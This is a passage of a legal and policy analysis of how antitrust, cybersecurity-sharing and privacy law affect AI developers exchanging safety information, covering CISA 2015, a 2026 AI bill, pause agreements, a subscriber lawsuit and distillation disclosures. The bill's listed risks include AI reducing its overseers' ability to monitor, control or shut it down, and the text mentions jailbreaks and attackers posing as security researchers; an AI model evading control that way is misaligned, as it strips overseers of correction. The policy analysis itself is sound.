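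The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the harm lies mostly in collaborations that companies narrow or abandon before anyone can see them. This is plausible, but such harm is very hard to measure, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that never wanted to share from one whose lawyers told it not to.

Companies have several commercial reasons to withhold information. A developer reveals weaknesses in its own defences when it explains how someone copied its model. Reporting a dangerous new capability helps its competitors, and it may get nothing in return because the agreement is voluntary. The news could also leak and frighten customers. The Frontier Model Forum lists competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties and legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing. Clearer antitrust rules would not reduce the fear of competitive disadvantage.

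Ferguson in September questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. These criticisms mainly concern agreements to slow development, not exchanges of test results.

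Fear of antitrust law probably restricts what the companies discuss, but it does not stop them from talking altogether. They share jailbreaks and signs of distillation under the same law that they say prevents them from planning a joint response. Antitrust fear is a less convincing explanation for any reluctance to share capability reports, which carry less legal risk than joint countermeasures and which the Forum agreement already covers. The agencies could help to test this explanation by stating clearly that exchanging test results is acceptable. If members then shared no more than before, antitrust fear was not the main obstacle.

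### Companies left outside

The Forum's channel does not help if the rival that most needs a warning is not a member. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are any startups. The Forum planned to begin sharing with non-members on a trial basis, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, a smaller company could release a model with a flaw that all six members already know about.

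Excluding competitors can itself create antitrust risk. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper-owned news agency whose rules let members make it hard for their local competitors to join. This deprived those competitors of news that would have helped them compete for readers. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer can compete without the Forum's warnings more easily than a newspaper could without wire news. It would become closer if customers or insurers began to expect a level of security that only members could reach. The European Commission's guidelines raise a similar concern about exclusive information exchanges that put outsiders at a serious disadvantage. The Forum could reduce this risk by admitting any developer that meets published security standards, although each new member would increase the risk of leaks.

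Project Glasswing has drawn the most direct criticism of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that the project could violate section 1 in two ways. The partners share technical data and best practices in private, which could help them align their market conduct. The project could also amount to a group boycott, because the companies left out cannot secure their products with the same tool. Google can fix its browser before a smaller competitor can, and CrowdStrike gets a head start on smaller security firms. Singh adds that nobody has explained how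 Anthropic chose the members, and that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and the predicted harms did not appear.

One weakness of the boycott argument is that Singh gives no evidence that Google or any other partner helped choose who got access, despite referring to a collective decision to exclude outsiders. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers, and in NYNEX v. Discon (1998) the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. If Anthropic decided alone, the arrangement looks more like a supplier selecting its customers, and a court would apply the rule of reason. Outsiders also had an alternative, since OpenAI runs its own programme giving trusted security workers access to its models, as Meserole told Congress.

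The exchange among the partners is a more serious concern because several of them compete directly. As with the Forum, much depends on whether they discuss only flaws and patches or also products.

The project's defenders can also point to benefits for people outside it. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer. At the June hearing in Hendrix, Representative Seth Magaziner said that large financial institutions had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities with Mythos, and that the damage could have been enormous without the head start. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the same hearing that only 6% of the 1,500 flaws disclosed through Mythos had been fixed. This backlog is a reason to keep the model away from attackers for longer, but also a reason to let more defenders use it, and Cable favoured wider access.

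Singh proposes that the partners request a business review letter from the Justice Department. The department could then examine what they may exchange, how long the exclusive access should last, and whether anyone is using the model to improve commercial products instead of fixing flaws. It can issue such letters quickly when officials want to, as it did for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the boycott argument fails, this is sensible advice for the next developer that holds back a dangerous model. That developer should also choose the partners itself and publish its reasons, because a rival denied access will otherwise suspect that the partners made the choice.

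## The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law and the AI bill modelled on it

Companies that defend computer networks once worried about antitrust law much as AI developers do now. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to exchange information about cyberattacks, especially with competitors, because their lawyers had warned them of the antitrust risk. The agencies responded with a joint policy statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. They explained that threat information is usually technical. A malware signature, for example, does not reveal the prices or business plans of the company that shares it.

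The statement could not prevent a customer or a state attorney general from suing, and it did nothing about privacy or trade secrets. Schnabel and Crane write in Just Security that enough uncertainty remained that Congress needed to legislate. President Obama signed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, 20 months after the statement. The act is usually called CISA 2015 and is easily confused with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

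### One statute for three legal problems

CISA 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program, a way of exploiting it, or the traces an attacker leaves. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or limits an attack. The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides privacy statutes that might otherwise forbid the disclosure.

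Exchanging this information with a competitor, or helping the competitor deal with a threat, does not violate federal antitrust law or most state antitrust law. This exemption does not cover price fixing, market division or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition, such as the date of a company's next product launch.

Before sharing, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to a threat. In the sample report, the developer would have to delete the names of the engineer's colleagues, because nobody needs them to understand the flaw, but could keep an attacker's account name. The duty is fairly light, since it covers only what the company knows at the time. Even so, inspectors general have found no unlawful sharing of personal information in recent reviews, according to the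 Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

Information that companies give the government under the law is exempt from FOIA and its state equivalents, and officials have no discretion to release it. Giving it to a federal agency does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, so a company in Qwest's position would have kept its privilege. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists these among the law's important protections, along with limits on liability. Regulators generally may not use the information to act against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing security rules.

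The protection is weaker when a company shares information with a competitor. The competitor must respect any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, but the statute does not preserve privilege in a document shown to another company.

Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that complied with the law. When a company sends information to the government, it usually gets this protection only if it used Homeland Security's channel, so an email to CAISI probably would not qualify.

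### Why most of a capability report falls outside the law

The flaws in particular control products and the methods the model used to exploit them both fit the definition of an indicator. The developer could therefore tell a rival about those flaws today with the protection of CISA 2015. The statute's definition of "information system" names industrial control systems, so the Congressional Research Service appears to be mistaken when it writes that the definitions do not expressly capture them.

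The broader finding that the model can keep discovering such flaws would be much harder to fit under the statute, which defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system or the data in it. A model sitting on its developer's servers has not acted against anyone. A lawyer could argue that the model's ability is an attribute of attacks to come, since indicators include "any other attribute" of a threat. This argument is possible, but few companies would want to be the first to try it in court.

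Homeland Security's automated sharing programme defines an indicator even more narrowly, as a technical sign that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a break-in may already have happened. A result from a simulated plant six weeks before release is not a sign of any of these.

Findings about pathogens or nuclear weapons fall outside the law unless they also involve a cyberattack. Jailbreaks are a borderline case because the safeguard they defeat may protect the public rather than a computer, as when it stops a model from explaining nerve agents. Distillation is also a borderline case, because the statute excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A company that distils a rival's model may do little more than open many accounts and ask many questions. If it used stolen passwords, the rival could share the details more safely.

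The developer could sensibly split its report, sending the flaws under CISA 2015 and the rest under ordinary law. But the information a rival most needs would be in the part sent under ordinary law.

### Repeated lapses

Congress originally gave the law ten years. It expired on 1 October 2025, and the bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it from 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015*. President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive to the original expiry. That renewal ran until 30 September, and Security Magazine reports a further extension to 11 December 2026. As of 5 December, Congress does not seem to have passed a longer extension, so the protections could end within a week.

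Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. ArcaMax reports that a long-term renewal has stalled partly because of political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the law's initials, CISA. It also reports that a bipartisan draft AI bill would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much companies rely on legal protection. The Congressional Research Service warned that some private exchanges might collapse without it, yet Computer Weekly reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. This is weak evidence that companies can do without the law, because the gap lasted six weeks, information shared before it remained protected, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law retroactively. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the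 security firm BreachLock, told Security Magazine that the recurring uncertainty changes companies' calculations even before the law expires.

### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced a similar law for AI, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that deal with any of six "covered" risks, defined as the potential for AI to:

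- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure in a way likely to have a significant impact on security, public health or safety;
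- substantially reduce the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or substantially help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The word "potential" makes the list much more useful for capability reports than CISA 2015 or California's incident reports, because no attack has to have happened. The bill covers risks that arise during training and testing as well as after release, so the sample report would fit under weapons and probably under infrastructure too. A report about pathogen design would also qualify.

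The AI bill would let two or more non-federal entities exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. Non-federal entities include private companies of any size, not just members of the Frontier Model Forum, and assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Their "exclusive purpose" would have to be security, so no more than an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. A recipient would have to use the information for security and maintain reasonable internal controls against other uses. A developer could do this by giving the information only to its safety staff.

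The bill uses a shortened version of CISA 2015's list of forbidden conduct. It would still not permit exchanges of prices or costs, but it omits customer lists and plans for future competition. The bill therefore doesn't automatically exclude the planned release date in the sample report from protection. The developer would have to show that it shared the date for security, perhaps because the rival needed to know how quickly to prepare. Leaving the date out would be safer, and the sponsors should probably restore the two omitted items.

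The bill offers weaker protection from lawsuits than CISA 2015. Under the 2015 law, a court must promptly dismiss a suit over protected sharing. The new exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill specifies. Good faith depends on what people were thinking. Proving it usually requires handing over emails and questioning witnesses, so a developer might spend years in court even if it won.

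The protection would also cover agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Companies planning such an agreement would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay.

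The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies' conduct if they failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, the court could stop the conduct if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Antitrust judges do not usually decide such questions. The government might argue, for example, that a pause by American developers would let Chinese ones overtake them. It could not win merely by showing that the pause had made AI subscriptions more expensive.

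Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) show that both chambers sent the bill to their judiciary committees. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Representative Latta's earlier draft from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), lists nearly the same risks but gives the government more control. Companies would have notified both the FTC and the attorney general, and either could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the companies have to convince a court instead, and the FTC has no stated role. The July bill also expressly protects companies that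 "enter into agreements" to delay, whereas the June text protected exchanges of information to coordinate strategies for delaying.

The print that Latta sought to amend was apparently the House version of the annual defence bill, to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defence legislation before further negotiations. The exemption seems to have been dropped afterwards, since AI companies were still asking for one in October. None appears to have become law by early December.

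### What the bill leaves out

The 2026 bill addresses only one of the three legal problems that Congress tackled together in 2015.

| | CISA 2015 | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyberattacks, software flaws and defences | Six AI risks |
| Agreements to delay a product | Not covered | Covered after notice to the Justice Department |
| Personal information | Company must remove it if it is not directly related to a threat | No rule |
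| Freedom of information requests | Exempts what companies share with the government | Exempts only notices of a planned delay |
| Trade secrets and privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive them | No rule |
| Use by regulators | Mostly barred | Restricted only for notices |

If the developer sent the sample report to a rival, the developer would still need a confidentiality agreement to protect its test results. The internal controls would help a little, but they are a condition of the recipient's antitrust defence and do not give the developer a right to sue. The utility could still complain that the developer had disclosed its configuration file without permission. Privacy law would apply to the colleagues' names as it does now.

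A report to CAISI would gain even less, because the exemption covers only exchanges between non-federal entities. How well the government protected the developer's secrets would still depend on FOIA Exemption 4 and any agreement the developer had negotiated.

The sponsors could fix most of these problems by copying a few more clauses from the 2015 law. The bill already takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from that law. Because the law may soon expire again, the sponsors should write those definitions out in full in the bill.

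### When a warning becomes an agreement to delay

A rival that reads the sample report will want to know what the developer plans to do about it. If the developer says it will hold the model back until patches for the control software are available, and the rival says it will do the same, the two companies may have moved from exchanging information to restricting output. A court can find an agreement even if neither company has signed anything.

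Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how antitrust risk can vary. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop developing similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The antitrust risk is high if the companies sign a mutual promise to stop, but low if each decides for itself, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to joint conduct.

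A middle option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but if one company failed a test, another would still have to take its product off the market. A pause works only if companies notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating, and each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

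The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Professional Engineers* largely prevents a developer from defending the pause in court by arguing that it saved lives. The engineers' code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and the Court rejected the argument that this ban on price competition protected public safety. The trial judge had made no finding on whether price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that none was necessary, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

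Developers can point out that a three-week delay to patch named products would be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which applied to every project, simple or complicated. Felstead suggests that a court might also be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. Harm to non-customers is not new, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is new, but the Court did not say that a sufficiently large danger would change its answer.

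*Professional Engineers* does not make every safety rule illegal. The Court accepted that professional standards can promote competition. For example, companies that agree on a method for testing models may help customers compare them. But agreeing on how to measure a danger is very different from agreeing not to sell the product.

### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. He thought the government did not need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal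 agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also allege that this gives subscribers less for their money. The complaint cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public.

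The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They could hardly argue otherwise about the lobbying, because antitrust law generally does not punish companies for lobbying together. They therefore need to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and their case may be weak on this point, because praising a rival's essay is not obviously a promise to do what it proposes. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The subscribers also have to show that the alleged slowdown harmed them.

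The companies' public statements still give the plaintiffs more evidence than most conspiracy plaintiffs have at the start. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, their lawyers can request private messages between the companies, perhaps including warnings about dangerous capabilities. Having to hand over a warning would not make it illegal, but one that ended "we assume you will hold off too" could be very useful to the plaintiffs. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

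Politicians have shown little support for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Even a friendly administration could not have granted Amodei's waiver on its own, because a Justice Department promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

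### Routes that already exist

Companies can already seek some protection without a new law.

| Route | What the government does | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Says whether it currently intends to sue | None | Only if the Justice Department were willing to say it would not object |
| Registered research venture | Publishes a notice of the venture | Rule of reason; damages limited to actual loss | No |
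| Defense Production Act agreement | Sponsors, approves and supervises the agreement | Gives participants a defence | Possibly |

Business review letters have helped with information sharing before. In 2000 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge an electricity research institute's plan to exchange cybersecurity information. In 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, which was setting up a platform for members to share reports of cyberattacks. A plan for exchanging capability reports is close enough to these to have a good chance of the same answer. The FTC can issue comparable advisory opinions. One drawback is that the department normally makes requests and letters public, so a developer could describe its procedure for warnings but should not describe an actual dangerous finding.

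To register a venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies must notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's aims. Schnabel and Crane object that fast-moving collaboration between researchers often has no formal contract to register. That objection is fair for an unplanned warning, but weaker for the Frontier Model Forum, which took a year to write its agreement. Registration would not help with an agreement to pause, because the statute excludes most agreements that restrict members' products or their other research.

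The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the executive branch do what Amodei wanted. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors if it finds conditions that may directly threaten the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, including private ones.

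The government used this section during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency consulted industry in May 2020 and in August completed an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. Three months is too long to wait to share a single urgent warning, but it is acceptable for setting up a standing arrangement that companies could use when they have a warning to share.

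Section 708 has two disadvantages for AI developers. Federal officials must sponsor and attend the meetings, whereas Amodei wanted the companies to be able to talk without the government. The companies also need an administration that wants them to coordinate, and the current administration has called their request moat-digging. It might be more receptive to a narrower proposal covering only test results and attacks by foreign companies.

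### Exemption, guidance or no relief

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for an exemption. Their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, drew up a proposal last year and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are advocates, but their argument does not depend on trusting AI companies. They say technical researchers often find risks that also affect other companies' models. The law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let those researchers contact their counterparts directly, and a legal review takes time that a small company may not have. Guidance from the agencies would help, but like the 2014 statement, it would not prevent suits by private plaintiffs or claims under state law.

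Schnabel and Crane's argument for protecting joint delays depends on distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. A developer might release a model that is good at hacking only to trusted partners, partly to keep Chinese companies from copying it. If a rival sells a comparable model to the public, those companies can copy that one instead, so holding a model back achieves much less unless other developers do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities by mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025, so even a short delay could matter to defenders. Schnabel and Crane add that several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days with a new model but fear falling behind if they do so alone.

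The problem is real, but the 2015 law is a precedent for only half of the solution. CISA 2015 protects exchanges of information and assistance, but it has never allowed software companies to agree to keep products off the market. There is also little evidence of how much private sharing the law produced. Homeland Security's automated programme mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, although companies also share in ways the programme does not record.

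Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November preferred guidance without an exemption. One warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies can correct bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad statute. Several suggested business review letters, and one insisted that the agencies answer promptly. The Chamber had asked about companies slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers are better evidence against exempting joint delays than against protecting the sharing of test results. The Chamber did not publish the experts' names or the number who held each view.

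Guidance would probably be enough for many ordinary warnings. Courts already judge exchanges of technical information under the rule of reason, and lawyers mostly need an official example to cite. The Justice Department or the FTC could publish one without waiting for Congress. But guidance has limits, and no statement by either agency would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption, and FTC chair Ferguson doubts the companies' sincerity. Their motives are hard to establish, since a developer might honestly want both regulation that binds everyone and permission to cooperate until it arrives. The better argument against an exemption is that Congress could order a pause itself when models reach a dangerous threshold, and companies could obey without being exempted. Elected officials would decide when the danger justified a delay, and the rule would also bind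 developers that had refused to join a voluntary pact. But Congress is too slow to help a company that is six weeks from a release.

The critics' case is strongest against the bill's secrecy provisions. A notice of a planned delay would be exempt from FOIA, and the Justice Department could use it only to seek an injunction. The bill preserves the right of customers and excluded startups to sue over conduct that it does not exempt, but they might never learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back their products. A developer that was behind its competitors could also support a pause on safety grounds, knowing that it would gain time to catch up. The companies would have to prove that they had no substantial purpose of this kind, but only if somebody found out about the agreement and sued.

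Congress could protect information sharing without protecting joint delays. The protection for sharing mostly confirms what courts would probably allow anyway, and it would be more useful with CISA 2015's rules on personal data and secrets added. Joint delays need more supervision than a letter to the Justice Department. At a minimum, the department should have to approve each delay, set an end date and disclose publicly that the delay exists, even if the dangerous finding behind it has to stay secret.

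## Evidence taken from users' accounts and conversations

The 2026 bill has no rule on personal information, although some of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from users' accounts and conversations. A company's own tests show what a model can do when staff ask it for something harmful. A conversation with a real attacker also shows how the attacker phrased the request, what the model supplied and who the target was. The conversation may identify the user, the intended victims and anyone named in a document the user pasted in.

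Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group of hackers, which Google calls UNC6418, that used its Gemini model to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. To make that connection, Google had to know which accounts the hackers had asked about and which ones they later attacked. It published neither list, but reported that it had shut down the hackers' own accounts. For another group, the China-based APT31, Google published one line of a prompt, in which the user posed as a security researcher, but did not name the American targets.

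Google protected the people involved but gave other developers little data to compare with their own. It reported that no government-backed group had achieved a breakthrough with AI, but not how often Gemini's answers worked or whether a search engine would have done as well. Other developers could learn to watch for hackers posing as security researchers, but they could not tell whether their own models helped hackers more than Gemini did.

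### The distillation disclosures of 2026

The largest disclosures drawn from user accounts concern distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. On 12 February 2026, Google and OpenAI reported attempts to copy their models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

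| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods and timing linked the accounts; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer vision and the use of software tools | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
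| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted the company's published product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so Anthropic had to link the accounts before it could detect the campaign. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

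OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a House committee. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside routing services that hid the source of the requests. It said the employees had also written code to collect the models' answers automatically. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not eliminated it.

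Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said Chinese firms were behind the activity that all three companies disclosed. Google's report does not support this, because Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world without naming any of them.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. Distillation is often legitimate, as Anthropic accepts, so the company's accusation depends mainly on the false accounts and the breach of its terms. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's later Fable model.

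Anthropic's attributions are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because the company published none of the underlying metadata. Publishing it would have exposed individual researchers, and perhaps innocent people whose identities the resellers had used.

The volume of the exchanges is much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. It argues that even a third of this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have gone into one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek made under 1% of the exchanges. If they were of average length, its share was roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than that stage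 is thought to have used.

### Whether US law treats chatbots like email

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications companies may reveal about their customers. It covers "electronic communication services", such as email, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Congress wrote both definitions decades before chatbots were widely used, and lawyers disagree about whether either definition covers them.

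In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that they do. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. A Homeland Security agent also cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are dated.

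A company does not become a communications provider merely because customers communicate with it. In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed a privacy suit against JetBlue, which had passed passenger records to a defence contractor, because an airline with a booking website was not a provider under the Act. An AI developer could similarly argue that it sells answers, not a communications service. The comparison is fairly weak, because a chatbot also stores and processes customers' documents, as a cloud service does.

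A more serious objection to applying the Act is that developers use the data for their own purposes. The Act's protection for remote computing does not apply if the provider may access the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's limits because they used customers' content for their own business. A developer that trains its models on chats might fall outside for the same reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling a break with nearly 40 years of precedent and urged California's Supreme Court to review it (EFF, 2024). The ruling would have the perverse result that a company that made more use of its customers' conversations would face fewer limits on sharing them.

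A cautious developer should assume that the Act applies. Its basic rules treat conversations and account records differently:

| | To a rival or another private recipient | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of conversations | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden without an exception or legal process, such as a warrant |
| Account records | Allowed | Forbidden without an exception or legal process |

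The Act therefore allows a developer to send a rival a list of suspicious accounts, but bars it from volunteering the same list to CAISI unless an exception applies. The Act reflects more fear of government surveillance than of companies trading such records.

One exception allows a disclosure needed to protect the provider's own "rights or property". It fits distillation well, because a developer that warns others about a network of false accounts is trying to protect its own model. But CNAS says it is unsettled whether the exception covers industry-wide sharing. A court might accept a company's warning about its own attackers but be less willing to accept an ongoing exchange that mostly benefits others. The exception fits poorly when a user asks a model about pathogens, because that user endangers the public rather than the developer's property.

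For the sample report, it would be simpler for the developer to ask the utility's engineer for consent to share the session. The Act would not protect the colleagues named in the configuration file, because it does not require their consent. It might not protect the engineer either, because its limits on disclosure apply only to services offered "to the public", and a preview for a few chosen customers may not count.

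### The emergency exception and Tumbler Ridge

An emergency exception allows but does not oblige a provider to give a government agency conversations or account records if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a Canadian user whose conversations had described gun violence. The company considered telling the police but decided it had not found an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police and later loosened its rules for reporting users.

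OpenAI's test for warning the police was stricter than the Act's. Congress removed a requirement of "immediate" danger in 2002, so staff could have relied on the exception if they honestly believed that the police needed to know at once. But OpenAI had decided that the danger was not imminent, so it could hardly have claimed that disclosure was urgent. The company's own judgement, rather than the law, was the main obstacle to a warning.

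The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which leaves out the Canadian police. Read literally, the Act would have let OpenAI send them the account records, as it could to any private recipient, but OpenAI would have had to send the conversations to an American agency such as the FBI, which could then have warned Canada.

The exception is of little use for most capability reports, because a finding that an unreleased model could help someone attack a waterworks does not usually create an emergency, as a user actually carrying out the attack would.

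### Four kinds of data that companies could share

CNAS suggests that companies exchange account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts to detect distillation. It wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that this is lawful. Its proposal would not protect the sharing of legitimate users' personal information, a limit similar to CISA 2015's duty to remove such information. The four kinds of data differ a lot in how much they reveal about users and how well they detect distillation.

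**Account indicators** include email addresses, payment details and the age of an account. They are the most useful for linking false accounts and also the most personal. If a distiller opened an account with a stolen card, the name on the card belongs to the victim of the theft, and a rival company that received the name might ban the wrong person. Companies should therefore share the reason for suspicion along with the name, and give people a way to appeal.

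**Network origins**, mainly IP addresses, are account records under the Act. They reveal less about a person than an email address does, and OpenAI tells private litigants that it may be unable to find an account from an IP address alone. But many people can share an IP address. The resellers CNAS describes carry ordinary coding and translation requests alongside the distillers' traffic and replace blocked servers quickly, so a shared blocklist could cut off innocent customers after the distillers had moved on.

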